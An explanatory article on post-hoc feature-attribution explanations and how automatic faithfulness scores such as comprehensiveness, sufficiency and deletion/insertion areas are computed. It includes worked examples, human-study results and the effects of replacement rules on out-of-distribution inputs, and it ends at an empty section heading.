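# Evaluating highlighted-feature explanations without human studies: how erasure and deletion scores work, and how they can be gamed

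## Highlighted-feature explanations and why their correctness cannot be checked directly

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. It might label a film review "positive" or "negative", a photograph as one of a thousand kinds of object, or a card payment as "fraud" or "legitimate". Many classifiers are neural networks with millions of parameters, and nobody can learn why a particular review was labeled positive by reading the parameters. So researchers have developed post-hoc explanations, which are accounts of a prediction produced after training, without changing the model. One of the most common forms highlights parts of the input. Each feature (a word, a pixel, a column of a table) gets a number for how much it contributed to the prediction, and the display shows features with high numbers in a strong color. Researchers call the list of numbers an attribution or, for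 images, a saliency map. A rationale is a subset of the features, often the handful with the highest numbers.

Incorrect highlights can hide a model's flaws. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Zhou and Shah, 2022) mentions a skin cancer detector that may work by spotting the marks surgeons leave on the skin. If so, an attribution that highlights the marks would give a hospital reason not to use the model. An attribution that highlighted the mole instead would falsely reassure the hospital, and a doctor could not tell from the picture that it was wrong.

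### How the usual methods assign scores

Suppose a model gives the review "A superb, moving film" a 0.95 probability of being positive, and its output depends only on the words "superb" and "moving". The probability stays at 0.95 as long as either word remains, and drops to 0.50 when both are removed. An explanation should clearly highlight both words, but it is less clear how much importance it should give each one, and the usual methods differ on this.

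Gradient saliency scores each word by how sensitive the network's output is to small changes in the word's embedding, the vector of numbers that represents it. The method computes the rate at which the output would change with each of those numbers, and the word's score is the length of the vector of these rates. A word whose effect has already leveled off can therefore score close to zero.

Integrated gradients gets around the leveling-off by adding up slopes along a route. The route starts at a baseline input $x'$ that stands for "nothing here", such as all-zero embeddings, and runs in a straight line to the real input $x$. With $f$ for the model's output, the score of coordinate $i$ is

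$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha ,$$

and all the scores together add up to $f(x) - f(x')$.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) builds a simple approximation of the model that only needs to be accurate near one input. For text, LIME makes many copies of the sentence with random words removed, runs the model on each, and fits a linear regression to the outputs, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. A word's score is its coefficient in that regression.

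SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) takes over a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Let $v(S)$ be the model's expected output when only the features in the set $S$ are present. Feature $i$ out of $d$ features then gets

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,d\} \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

which is the change from adding the feature, averaged over every order in which the features could arrive. The exact sum needs $2^d$ sets, so in practice programs estimate it from a sample.

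Occlusion is the simplest of the lot. Remove one word, leave the others, and record how far the output falls.

Some researchers treat a model's own attention weights as importance scores. In a transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, each layer uses these weights to rebuild a word's representation as a weighted average over the input words. Others dispute that the weights show importance, as Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) recount in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*.

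On the film review, occlusion gives every word a score of zero, because removing one adjective changes nothing while the other remains. The Shapley value gives each adjective 0.225, because the first one added raises the output by 0.45, the second adds nothing, and each comes first in half of the orders. Neither calculation contains a mistake. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace such conflicts to choices that users rarely see, such as what counts as an absent feature and which baseline to use. They also cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Anyone who wants to use an attribution therefore needs a standard for choosing one.

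### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish two standards that people often confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model did, and plausibility is how convincing it looks to people.

An explanation that looks sensible can easily be wrong about the model. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) describes a classifier of huskies and wolves that relied on the background, snow or grass, because its training photographs were biased. A map that highlights the animal's face looks sensible but is wrong about this classifier, while one that highlights the snow is correct even though it looks broken.

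Plausibility is enough for some purposes. But Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's reasoning. They argue that a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case of all in this setting. They also think faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree. An explanation is an approximation and loses information, so a critic can always find some input on which it goes wrong, and no method would pass a strict yes-or-no test.

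### Why there is no answer key

Researchers can easily test the classifier by running it on labeled reviews held out of training and counting how often it agrees with the labels. They can't test the attribution this way, because they would need a list of the model's true reasons for each prediction, which is what the attribution is supposed to provide. They can't hire people to write the list either, because, as Jacovi and Goldberg put it, people who understood the model well enough to judge an interpretation would not need one.

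All of the model's parameters sit in a file, and a printout of them would be a perfectly faithful explanation. Colin and colleagues use such a printout as the extreme case of an explanation that is complete but that no person can understand. The film review shows that even a short description can be insufficient, because the model's behavior on the sentence fits in one line and still doesn't determine whether "superb" should score 0 or 0.225.

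People can mark the words or image regions they would rely on themselves, and explanations can be scored against those marks. Such scores measure agreement with people. A map that highlights the snow around a dog would score badly if the annotator had drawn a box around the dog, even if the model relied on the snow. The approach also works poorly for wrong predictions, which are the ones people most want explained, because the model by assumption did something a person would not have done. Explanations can be checked directly in the artificial case where researchers build a model so that they know in advance which features it uses.

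### Studies with people

When there is no answer key for explanations, the obvious next step is to show them to people. The crudest way is to look at the maps and judge whether they make sense, but *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) found that relying on visual inspection alone can mislead.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that people are poor at noticing a wrong explanation. The researchers invented a classifier that sorted curves by a peak or valley in one short stretch, so they could set the heatmap's correctness exactly, at 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% overlap with that stretch. Two hundred participants, about fifty per level, practiced with feedback and then predicted the classifier's decision on 20 new curves. They got 69.0%, 62.5%, 54.4% and 52.5% right, respectively, where guessing gives 50%. Yet 37% of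 the people with the worst heatmaps agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of those with perfect ones. Even the prediction test grades explanations only coarsely, since it showed no meaningful difference between 70% and 55% correctness, and the comparison of 85% with 100% was inconclusive.

Other studies measure whether explanations help people do a task. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) tested this with 320 lay users and ResNet-34, an image classifier trained on the thousand categories of ImageNet. Each user saw an image, the classifier's top label and its confidence score, and decided whether the label was correct. Some users saw nothing else. Others also saw a heatmap from GradCAM, which uses gradients in the network's last convolutional layer, or from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the pixels that best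 preserve the prediction. Another group saw a map of the most eye-catching object, made by a separate program without using the classifier, and another saw the three most similar training images. Half of the study used images from all of ImageNet, and the other half used only its 120 dog breeds. In both halves, the classifier labelled a third of the images correctly and a third incorrectly, and the remaining third contained small alterations designed to fool it.

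| Shown with the image, label and confidence score | Users' accuracy, ImageNet (%) | Users' accuracy, dogs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 72.44 | 61.71 |
| GradCAM heatmap | 72.58 | 60.56 |
| Extremal Perturbation heatmap | 73.85 | 56.67 |
| Eye-catching-object map | 72.06 | 61.67 |
| Three similar training images | 76.08 | 57.20 |

On ImageNet, the three kinds of heatmap did not differ significantly, although one of them did not depend on the classifier. On dogs, users did significantly worse with Extremal Perturbation than with no explanation. Heatmaps look better if one drops the altered images and weights the rest by how often each kind occurs in practice. On ImageNet, the classifier alone then scored 80.79%, users with confidence scores 84.79%, and users with heatmaps up to 88.77%. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a systematic review, likewise found that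 adding saliency maps to confidence scores helped people in some studies, made no difference in others and did harm in others.

Nguyen and colleagues then checked whether automatic scores could have predicted which heatmaps would help users. The scores' correlations with users' accuracy were between 0.15 and 0.22 for GradCAM on ImageNet, and between −0.12 and 0.07 in every other case. But all three scores they tested measure how well a heatmap overlaps with a box that a person drew around the object. It is not very surprising that this overlap gives little information about a classifier's reasons, and the result doesn't apply to scores that query the model.

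Colin and colleagues tested a score of that second type, the deletion score, which tracks the model's confidence as the highlighted pixels are removed. They trained 1,150 participants to predict a classifier's output, with or without explanations from six attribution methods, and tested them on new images without explanations. The best method multiplied people's accuracy by 1.34 on the huskies and wolves, but no method helped on a pair of fox species from ImageNet. Across methods, better deletion scores correlated weakly or even negatively with usefulness. This comparison has few data points, since it covers six methods on the two datasets where explanations helped. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), which appears to draw on the same experiment, reports that two other automatic scores predict usefulness no better.

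The most recent test, *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026), used tables of data instead of images. Its 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, reviewed 3,735 cases with eight variants of the Shapley value. Five of the paper's seven authors work at Feedzai, a fraud-detection company. None of the variants reliably made the analysts more accurate, though several made them more confident. The analysts found the variant with the best deletion score the most confusing. The odds that an analyst called it clear were 0.57 times the average.

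Deletion scores may still be useful even if high-scoring explanations fail to help users, because an explanation can be faithful but too complicated to use. An explanation can also help users without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust the model when punctuation was highlighted and would make better decisions, even though the highlights reflect nothing of the model's reasoning. User performance is worth measuring, but it doesn't measure faithfulness, however many participants a study has.

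Human studies are also hard to scale. Results for one method, model and task don't transfer to others. Nguyen and colleagues found that heatmaps for the same classifier helped people with everyday objects and harmed their performance with dog breeds. Each new combination therefore needs new participants, as does each change a developer makes to a method. Colin and colleagues put the cost at $50 per method and scenario, which they call relatively modest, but testing ten methods on ten models and ten tasks would cost $50,000 at that price. The price is also for crowd workers who spend five to eight minutes each. Specialists are harder to find, and Nguyen and colleagues recruited only 11 machine learning experts, compared with 320 lay users. Time is a tighter limit than money. In interviews for *ExCritique* (2026), a tool for inspecting AI-generated explanations of all kinds, one participant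 named time as the main obstacle to reviewing explanations one by one across a whole dataset, and all the participants described automatic measures as an increasingly popular choice.

### The automatic alternative

An attribution is a claim that some features mattered to the output and others did not. Researchers instead test this claim by changing the features and running the model again. Zhou and Shah state the principle that the various scores share, which is that changing an important feature should have a large effect on the prediction. In the film review, deleting "superb" and "moving" lowers the output from 0.95 to 0.50, while deleting "a" and "film" leaves it unchanged. The test needs no labels or participants, and a computer can repeat it on every input in a dataset.

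Jacovi and Goldberg associate this kind of test with the assumption, which they report without endorsing, that the parts of an input contribute independently of one another. The two adjectives in the review do not contribute independently. Deleting "superb" alone leaves the output at 0.95, as if the word had played no part, so the assessment of an explanation depends on how many features one removes at a time.

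## How deletion and erasure scores are computed

An erasure score measures how removing the features that an explanation ranks highest, or keeping only those features, changes a model's output. The change depends on how many features are removed or kept, so most erasure scores average the results over several different numbers of features.

A program first ranks the features from most to least important according to the attribution. It takes the top $k$ as the rationale and alters the input by removing either the rationale or everything else. It can delete words or replace them with a mask token, and it can black out pixels, blur them or fill them with generated content. The choice of method affects the scores. The program then runs the model on the altered input and records the model's confidence in the class it predicted for the original, even if it now predicts another class. The program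 repeats this for other values of $k$ and for the other inputs in the dataset, then averages the results.

Most of these scores use only the order of the features, a property that Zhou and Shah call value-agnostic. For example, attributions of 0.9, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02 get the same score as attributions of 4, 3, 2 and 1. The order can depend on whether the software is set to sort by signed or absolute values. If "dull" has a large negative attribution in a positive review, it comes last when the program sorts by signed values and near the front when it sorts by absolute values. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), which evaluates explanations of image networks with the Quantus library, switched off the library's use of absolute values for all metrics but one.

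### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The two scores most common for text come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each label. Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability that model $m$ gives to class $j$, its prediction for the full text $x$. Let $r$ be the rationale and $x \setminus r$ the text without it. Then

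$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j .$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's confidence when the rationale is removed, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop when only the rationale is kept, so lower is better. The name "sufficiency" is easy to misread, because a high score means the rationale was not sufficient. Both scores can be negative. Negative comprehensiveness means the model became more confident without the words that supposedly drove its prediction.

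The formulas need a definite rationale, and an attribution only provides a ranking. DeYoung and colleagues offer two ways to cut it off. One sets $k$ to the average length of the human-marked rationales in the dataset. The other removes the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in turn and averages:

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|+1}\sum_{k=0}^{|\mathcal{B}|} \bigl[m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r_k)_j\bigr],$$

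where $\mathcal{B}$ is the set of five cut-offs and $r_k$ holds the tokens up to the $k$-th of them. The term for $k=0$, where nothing has gone yet, is zero. Percentages make long and short documents comparable, but they work awkwardly at the short end. The texts in one ERASER dataset, e-SNLI, average 16 tokens, so both 1% and 5% come to less than one token and the result depends on how the program rounds.

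A score means little without a baseline, so DeYoung and colleagues also scored random rankings, averaged over ten runs. On movie reviews, with a BERT-based classifier, random rankings got a comprehensiveness of 0.058 and a sufficiency of 0.330. LIME did better on both, with 0.187 and 0.093. On e-SNLI, where the model decides how two sentences relate logically, attention weights slightly beat random rankings on comprehensiveness (0.105 against 0.081) but did worse on sufficiency (0.583 against 0.487). A sufficiency of 0.3 would therefore be poor on the movie reviews but better than any tested method's score on e-SNLI.

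### A worked example

Suppose a classifier labels the review "superb acting but dull" positive with confidence 0.90, and an attribution ranks the words in the order they appear. The table shows the classifier's confidence in "positive" as a program removes the words in that order, and as it inserts them in the same order into an empty text.

| Words moved | Text after removal | Confidence | Text after insertion | Confidence |
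|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | superb acting but dull | 0.90 | (empty) | 0.50 |
| 1 | acting but dull | 0.40 | superb | 0.95 |
| 2 | but dull | 0.30 | superb acting | 0.92 |
| 3 | dull | 0.20 | superb acting but | 0.91 |
| 4 | (empty) | 0.50 | superb acting but dull | 0.90 |

Zhou and Shah average over every step, including the full and the empty text. During removal, confidence is 0, 0.50, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.40 below its original value, so comprehensiveness is 2.20/5 = 0.44. During insertion, the same differences are 0.40, −0.05, −0.02, −0.01 and 0, so sufficiency is 0.32/5 = 0.064.

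The empty text contributes to both averages, although the classifier's 0.50 for it carries no information about the four words. If the classifier gave the empty text 0.10 instead, with every other response unchanged, comprehensiveness would rise to 0.52 and sufficiency to 0.144. Sufficiency is positive here only because of the empty text, since the three steps with one, two or three words average about −0.03. Every ranking of the words includes the empty text, so the response to it can't change which attribution scores best on this review, but it can change a comparison between two classifiers, even if they respond identically to every text that contains a word. The binned comprehensiveness in ERASER avoids this because it never removes more than half of the text.

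Removal and insertion have only the full text and the empty text in common. A second classifier could give the same confidences throughout the removal column but only 0.55 to "superb", "superb acting" and "superb acting but". Comprehensiveness would still be 0.44, but sufficiency would rise from 0.064 to 0.29. Neither score determines the other, and the two can rank a pair of explanations differently, as Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*.

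### Areas over and under the curve

Averaging over $k$ goes back to work on images. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended a method that flipped single pixels in black-and-white images. They divided a color photograph into squares of 9 by 9 pixels, ranked the squares by a heatmap, and overwrote them with random colors, most relevant first. If $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ squares and $f$ is the classifier's score for the class, the area over the perturbation curve is

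$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\Bigl\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \Bigr\rangle ,$$

where the angle brackets denote the average over images and $L$ is the number of squares overwritten. Higher is better. Apart from the replacement rule and the choice of steps, this is averaged comprehensiveness. Samek and colleagues stopped at $L = 100$, which is 15.7% of the image, because they cared about the most relevant regions and not about how a heatmap orders the rest.

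"Evaluating the Visualization of What a Deep Neural Network Has Learned" compared three kinds of heatmap on three sets of photographs. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backward through the network, came first on all three sets. On one set, gradient heatmaps did worse than a random order. All five authors had helped develop layer-wise relevance propagation. They correctly point out that the evaluation score doesn't rely on the principle behind that method, but they also chose the test.

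An appendix to the same paper adds a second curve, for which the program overwrites the least relevant squares first. A good heatmap should keep this curve high for a long time, so Samek and colleagues measure the area between the two curves. In the worked example, removing the least important words first leaves "superb acting but", then "superb acting", then "superb". These are the texts in the insertion column, read from bottom to top, so if the program goes through the whole input with one replacement rule, the area between the curves equals comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, here 0.376. Zhou and Shah combine the two scores with the same subtraction, and Englebert, Cornu and De Vleeschouwer (2022), in *POLY-CAM*, do the equivalent for images by subtracting a deletion score from an insertion score.

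The deletion and insertion scores come from Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*. The deletion score is the area under the curve of the class probability as the program removes pixels in order of claimed importance, so lower is better. The insertion score is the same area as the program adds pixels in that order, so higher is better. If the area is the plain average over steps, the deletion area in the worked example is 2.30/5 = 0.46. Adding the comprehensiveness of 0.44 gives exactly 0.90, the original confidence, so deletion and comprehensiveness rank explanations identically on a given input. They are not interchangeable across inputs, because a prediction that starts at 0.50 has less area to lose than one that starts at 0.90. The insertion area is 0.836, which is 0.90 minus the sufficiency of 0.064.

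The deletion score also depends on how the area is computed. The trapezoid rule, a standard way to compute the area under a curve, gives half weight to the first and last points, so the deletion area here is 0.40 instead of 0.46. This difference matters with four words but hardly matters with hundreds of steps.

Petsiuk and colleagues used different replacement rules for their two scores. Deletion sets pixels to a constant value, while insertion starts from a blurred copy of the image, so deletion ends at a different image from the one insertion starts with. Their explanation method, also called RISE, averages thousands of random masks and gives more weight to those that keep the classifier confident. On ImageNet photographs and the classifier ResNet50, it got a deletion score of 0.108 and an insertion score of 0.727, compared with 0.123 and 0.677 for GradCAM. Here too, the same paper presented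 both the scores and the method that did best on them.

Some researchers trust deletion more than insertion. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) argues that deletion starts from the real image and stays near it for a while, whereas insertion starts from an arbitrary canvas, which is black in that paper. The paper also found that sharp maps tend to do well on deletion and spread-out maps on insertion, which it uses to explain why RISE did best on insertion and the paper's own method did best on deletion.

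### Counting changed decisions

Other scores ignore confidence and look only at the label. Zhou and Shah describe two of them. One, which they credit to Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), checks whether removing the single most important token changes the predicted class. With $g$ for the predicted class and $\tilde{x}^{(k)}$ for the input without its top $k$ features,

$$\mathrm{DF}_{\mathrm{MIT}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } g(\tilde{x}^{(1)}) \neq g(x), \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

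The other, from Serrano and Smith (2019), is the fraction of the $d$ features that the program must remove before the class changes:

$$\mathrm{DF}_{\mathrm{Frac}} = \frac{1}{d}\,\min\{k : g(\tilde{x}^{(k)}) \neq g(x)\},$$

with a value of 1 if the class never changes. In the worked example, removing "superb" takes the confidence below 0.50, so the first score is 1 and the second is 1/4. The first measure fails on texts with redundant evidence, such as "A superb, moving film", where no single removal changes the label and every explanation gets a zero.

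These are the values for the example, using plain averages:

| Score | Quantity | Example | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness, AOPC | Average fall in confidence as top words go | 0.44 | Higher |
| Deletion area | Average confidence as top words go | 0.46 | Lower |
| Sufficiency | Average gap to the original confidence as top words arrive | 0.064 | Lower |
| Insertion area | Average confidence as top words arrive | 0.836 | Higher |
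| Decision flip, top token | Whether the first removal changes the label | 1 | Higher |
| Decision flip, fraction | Share of words removed before the label changes | 0.25 | Lower |

### How often the model has to run

Computing both full curves for a text of $d$ words takes $2d$ model queries, because the two sequences of $d+1$ texts share two texts. That makes 8 queries for the four-word review and 38 for a sentence of 19 words, the average length in the dataset that Zhou and Shah used. The binned version in ERASER uses five cut-offs, so it needs only ten altered texts for the two scores, however long the document is.

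Those numbers are for a single ranking, and $d$ features have $d!$ possible rankings. The four words have 24, and 19 words have about $1.2 \times 10^{17}$. Different rankings produce many of the same texts, so 19 words require running only $2^{19}$, or 524,288, different texts, but that number doubles with every additional word. An evaluation therefore normally scores only the rankings produced by a few explanation methods. It can show which of these rankings scored best, but not how close that ranking is to the best possible one, unless someone searches for a better one.

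Scoring images takes more computation. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 of them, and *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (2023) notes that removing them one at a time is generally infeasible. Programs remove pixels in batches instead, so the order within a batch doesn't affect the score. Englebert and colleagues used 224 steps of 224 pixels for each curve, and tested sixteen explanation methods on 2,000 images and two networks. Deletion and insertion together then need about 1.8 million queries per method, or 28.7 million in total.

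Random replacement requires more computation because the test must be repeated to average out the randomness. Samek and colleagues overwrote 100 squares on 5,040 images and repeated the process ten times, which comes to about 5 million altered images for one heatmap method on one dataset. They report that two configurations took roughly 36 hours on a workstation with 20 processor cores. Making the explanations takes further computation. RISE ran ResNet50 on 8,000 masked copies of each image to produce its map.

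### Which scores toolkits and recent papers use

The scores introduced between 2015 and 2019 are still in use. *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) presents a language-model explanation toolkit with ten attribution methods and only two faithfulness metrics, insertion and deletion. According to its comparison, the language toolkits Captum and Ferret also have faithfulness metrics, while Inseq and SHAP have none. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) counts nine faithfulness metrics in Quantus, which has the most, two each in AIX360 and LEAF, and one in Captum.

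Captum's metric is infidelity, as *XAI-Units* (2025) notes, and it works differently from the scores above. It treats the attribution $\phi$ as a prediction of how much the output will change under a random perturbation $I$, and takes the average squared error:

$$\mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^{\top} I - [f(x) - f(x - I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

Lower scores are better, and the score depends on the sizes of the attributions as well as their order. If an attribution gives "superb" 0.30 and removing the word lowers the model's confidence by 0.50, that removal adds a squared error of 0.04.

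Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are still the usual pair of scores for text. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of explainable language models, calls them widely adopted and also lists the two decision-flip measures. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) applies the pair, at cut-offs from 10% to 50% of the tokens, to large language models with attention layers removed. *CID* (2025) uses the pair on medical tables. For images, *Less is More* (2025) reports deletion and insertion areas for CLIP, a model trained on images and text together, and for other multimodal models. Pereira and colleagues adapted an image score to tabular data by reshaping each row so that Quantus treated every column as a pixel.

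Papers use the names of these scores inconsistently. *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (2023) points out that pixel flipping and deletion are the same procedure. Pereira and colleagues describe selectivity as the general form of pixel flipping, while *Hidden Monotonicity* reports the two as separate metrics. *Generalized Attention Flow* (2025) defines AOPC as the average fall at a single percentage of masked tokens, without averaging over $k$. Under that definition, the worked example would score 0.60 with 50% of tokens masked, instead of 0.44.

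Papers also differ in whether a higher score is better and in which model output they measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) keeps the names comprehensiveness and sufficiency but computes the scores from predicted labels instead of confidence. Its sufficiency score is the share of cases where the kept tokens preserve the label, so higher is better, whereas in ERASER lower is better. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) gives the ERASER formulas, but its text describes sufficiency as removing the top tokens, which is what comprehensiveness does. It also tracks the probability of the correct label, while ERASER tracks that of the predicted label, so the two track different labels whenever the model is wrong.

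*Hidden Monotonicity* measures the fall in the logit, the raw class score before the network converts it to a probability. In a two-class model, a drop in probability from 0.999 to 0.99 looks negligible, but the gap between the two logits shrinks from 6.9 to 4.6. Scores from two papers are therefore comparable only if both used the same output, class, cut-offs and replacement rule.

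## What models do with inputs that have parts removed

In the worked example, the classifier's confidence for an empty text was 0.50, and both scores used that number. If the classifier had learned only from real reviews, nothing in its training determined what it should output for a text with no words. Partly erased inputs have a milder version of the same problem. A review full of mask tokens, or a photograph with black squares in it, is usually out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the data the model learned from. Every erasure score depends on how the model responds to such inputs.

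### Lost information or a strange input

Hooker and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that a fall in performance after parts of the input are removed is hard to interpret. Suppose a classifier's confidence that a photograph shows a dog drops from 0.9 to 0.4 when a program blacks out the region that an explanation ranks highest. The region may have contained the evidence for "dog", or it may have contained nothing important and the classifier reacted to the black patch itself. In the second case, the explanation gets credit it doesn't deserve.

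Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think this argument is too weak as it stands. For a given trained model, they say, replacing the pixels unambiguously caused the fall. Asking what the output would have been if the training data had included blacked-out photographs is asking about a different model.

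Hase and colleagues base their own argument on what people take an explanation to mean. Someone who sees a highlighted word expects that the model learned from its data to treat the word as evidence. They don't expect the highlight to depend on the random numbers that training started from, or on settings the developer chose. On out-of-distribution inputs it can depend on both, because the training data did not determine the model's output. Hase and colleagues call such explanations socially misaligned, a term they take from Jacovi and Goldberg for explanations that communicate a different kind of information than people expect. They apply the same argument to the scores.

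Their example uses BERT, a language model from 2018 that learned by filling in hidden words. Imagine that someone trains BERT to label single words as positive or negative, using a sentiment dictionary. To score an explanation of a one-word input, a program replaces the word with the mask token, BERT's placeholder for a hidden word. Comprehensiveness is then

$$f(\text{word}) - f(\text{mask token}).$$

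The dictionary has no entry for the mask token, so the second term depends on the starting parameters, the random seed and other training settings. Suppose two copies of the model, trained with different seeds, both give "superb" a 0.95 probability of being positive, but one gives the mask token 0.50 and the other 0.90. Highlighting "superb" scores a comprehensiveness of 0.45 for the first copy and 0.05 for the second, even if both copies give the same probability for every word in the dictionary.

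This case is extreme because the erasure removes the whole input. In a longer text, the remaining words still carry evidence that the model has learned to use, so the seed presumably matters less. Its effect should depend on how much the erased text differs from the text the model was trained on, which depends on the replacement rule.

### Five ways to remove a word

Hase and colleagues compared five replacement rules for text. The table shows how each one removes "superb" from "superb acting but dull".

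| Rule | What the model processes |
|---|---|
| Attention mask | All four words, but the network ignores "superb" when it builds the representations of the others |
| Mask token | The mask token, then "acting but dull" |
| Slice out | "acting but dull" |
| Zero vector | An embedding made of zeros, then "acting but dull" |
| Marginalize | Several versions with a word that a language model suggests in the gap; the results are combined, with likelier words counting for more |

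One study trained ten copies each of BERT and the closely related RoBERTa on two datasets. The task in SNLI is to judge how two sentences relate logically, and the task in SST-2 is to judge whether a sentence from a film review is positive. The study then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured how far accuracy fell under different rules for what to leave in their place. Accuracy falls under any rule because information is lost. But every rule removes the same tokens, so a difference between two rules must come from what each one leaves behind.

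The attention mask and the mask token did best. On SNLI, the better of the two beat the third-best rule by up to 1.61 points for BERT and up to 5.48 points for RoBERTa. On SST-2, the zero vector was up to 10.45 points worse than the mask token for BERT. Slicing words out, the method Hase and colleagues attribute to ERASER, was up to 4.72 points worse than the attention mask for RoBERTa on SST-2.

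Marginalizing is the only one of the five rules that produces ordinary-looking sentences, but it was more than ten times slower, and its accuracy was regularly more than 10 points below that of the best rule. The lower accuracy may be because the suggested words add their own meaning. If the language model fills the gap before "acting" with "terrible", the text looks normal, but the original label is now wrong. This would lower measured accuracy even though the classifier responded normally to the text. So the experiment is better evidence about the four rules that leave a gap than about the one that fills it.

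### Black, blurred and filled-in images

A convolutional network slides small filters across a complete grid of pixels, so erased pixels must be replaced with something, whereas a word can simply be left out of a sentence. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) studied how the replacement affects the predictions. They erased squares of 16 by 16 pixels from 10,000 ImageNet photographs, and for the convolutional network ResNet-50 they painted the squares black.

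The network labelled a photograph of a flatworm "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which squares were blacked out. With half of each image erased at random, its predictions were concentrated in a few classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Once a quarter of the image was black, most of its new predictions were unrelated to what remained visible. Predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant squares were erased first. Jain and colleagues call this effect of erasure missingness bias.

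They then tested whether an erasure score could still distinguish good explanations from bad ones. They removed the top-ranked squares and counted how many predictions stayed the same, using four rankings: three from LIME explanations (of the ResNet itself, a second ResNet trained with another seed, and a different kind of network) and one from random numbers. Removing squares by any of the four rankings changed the ResNet's predictions at about the same rate, because the black squares disrupted the predictions so much that their location hardly mattered.

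The other kind of network was a vision transformer, which cuts the image into squares and turns each one into a token. A program can drop the tokens of the erased squares, so nothing has to replace them. The scores worked as intended on this network. Erasing the squares highlighted by its own LIME explanations changed its predictions fastest, followed by those highlighted by a second vision transformer's explanations. Erasing the squares highlighted by the ResNet's explanations or by random ones changed few predictions. Painting the squares black did less harm to the vision transformer than to the ResNet, but more than dropping the tokens did.

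Other colors don't solve the problem for convolutional networks. Jain and colleagues got very similar results when they filled the removed parts with the dataset's average color, one random color per image, or a random color for each pixel. Blurring reduced the bias, but they could still roughly recognize the contents of a completely blurred photograph. A blurred region looks more natural partly because it keeps much of the original information.

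Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, found the same trade-off more generally. For each replacement rule, they measured how much information it removed, using the fall in the network's raw class scores, and how far it moved the image from what is normal for the network. No existing rule did well on both measures, including inpainting, where a generative model fills the gap with plausible content. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) had recommended inpainting and blurring as good candidates, while noting that the field has no agreed best method.

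Picard and colleagues also tried images made up entirely of the replacement. A classifier should give all classes nearly equal scores for such an image, but for most replacement rules the network confidently predicted a class. Deletion curves end at this image and insertion curves start from it. They propose generating a replacement image by adjusting its pixels until the activations in the network's second-to-last layer are zero. They report a better trade-off, but the image is different for every network, so comparing two networks this way means using two different replacement rules.

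The bias can also affect vision transformers, and it can point in a dangerous direction. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a vision transformer that correctly detects a brain tumor in a scan, then switches to "healthy" when black squares cover irrelevant parts of the scan and the tumor is still in view. They measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class $c$ on erased inputs and on complete ones:

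$$\sum_c P_{\text{erased}}(c)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{erased}}(c)}{P_{\text{complete}}(c)} .$$

If a model labels half of the complete scans "tumor" but only a fifth of those with parts erased, the measure, calculated with natural logarithms, is 0.19. It would be zero if the proportions stayed the same.

This formula is affected by the ambiguity that Hooker and colleagues raised. A model that sensibly switches to "healthy" because a black square covers the tumor also shifts the proportions. Sridhar and colleagues partly address this by showing that the shift persists when they avoid covering the central squares, where the tumor is most likely to be.

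### Whether the rule changes which method wins

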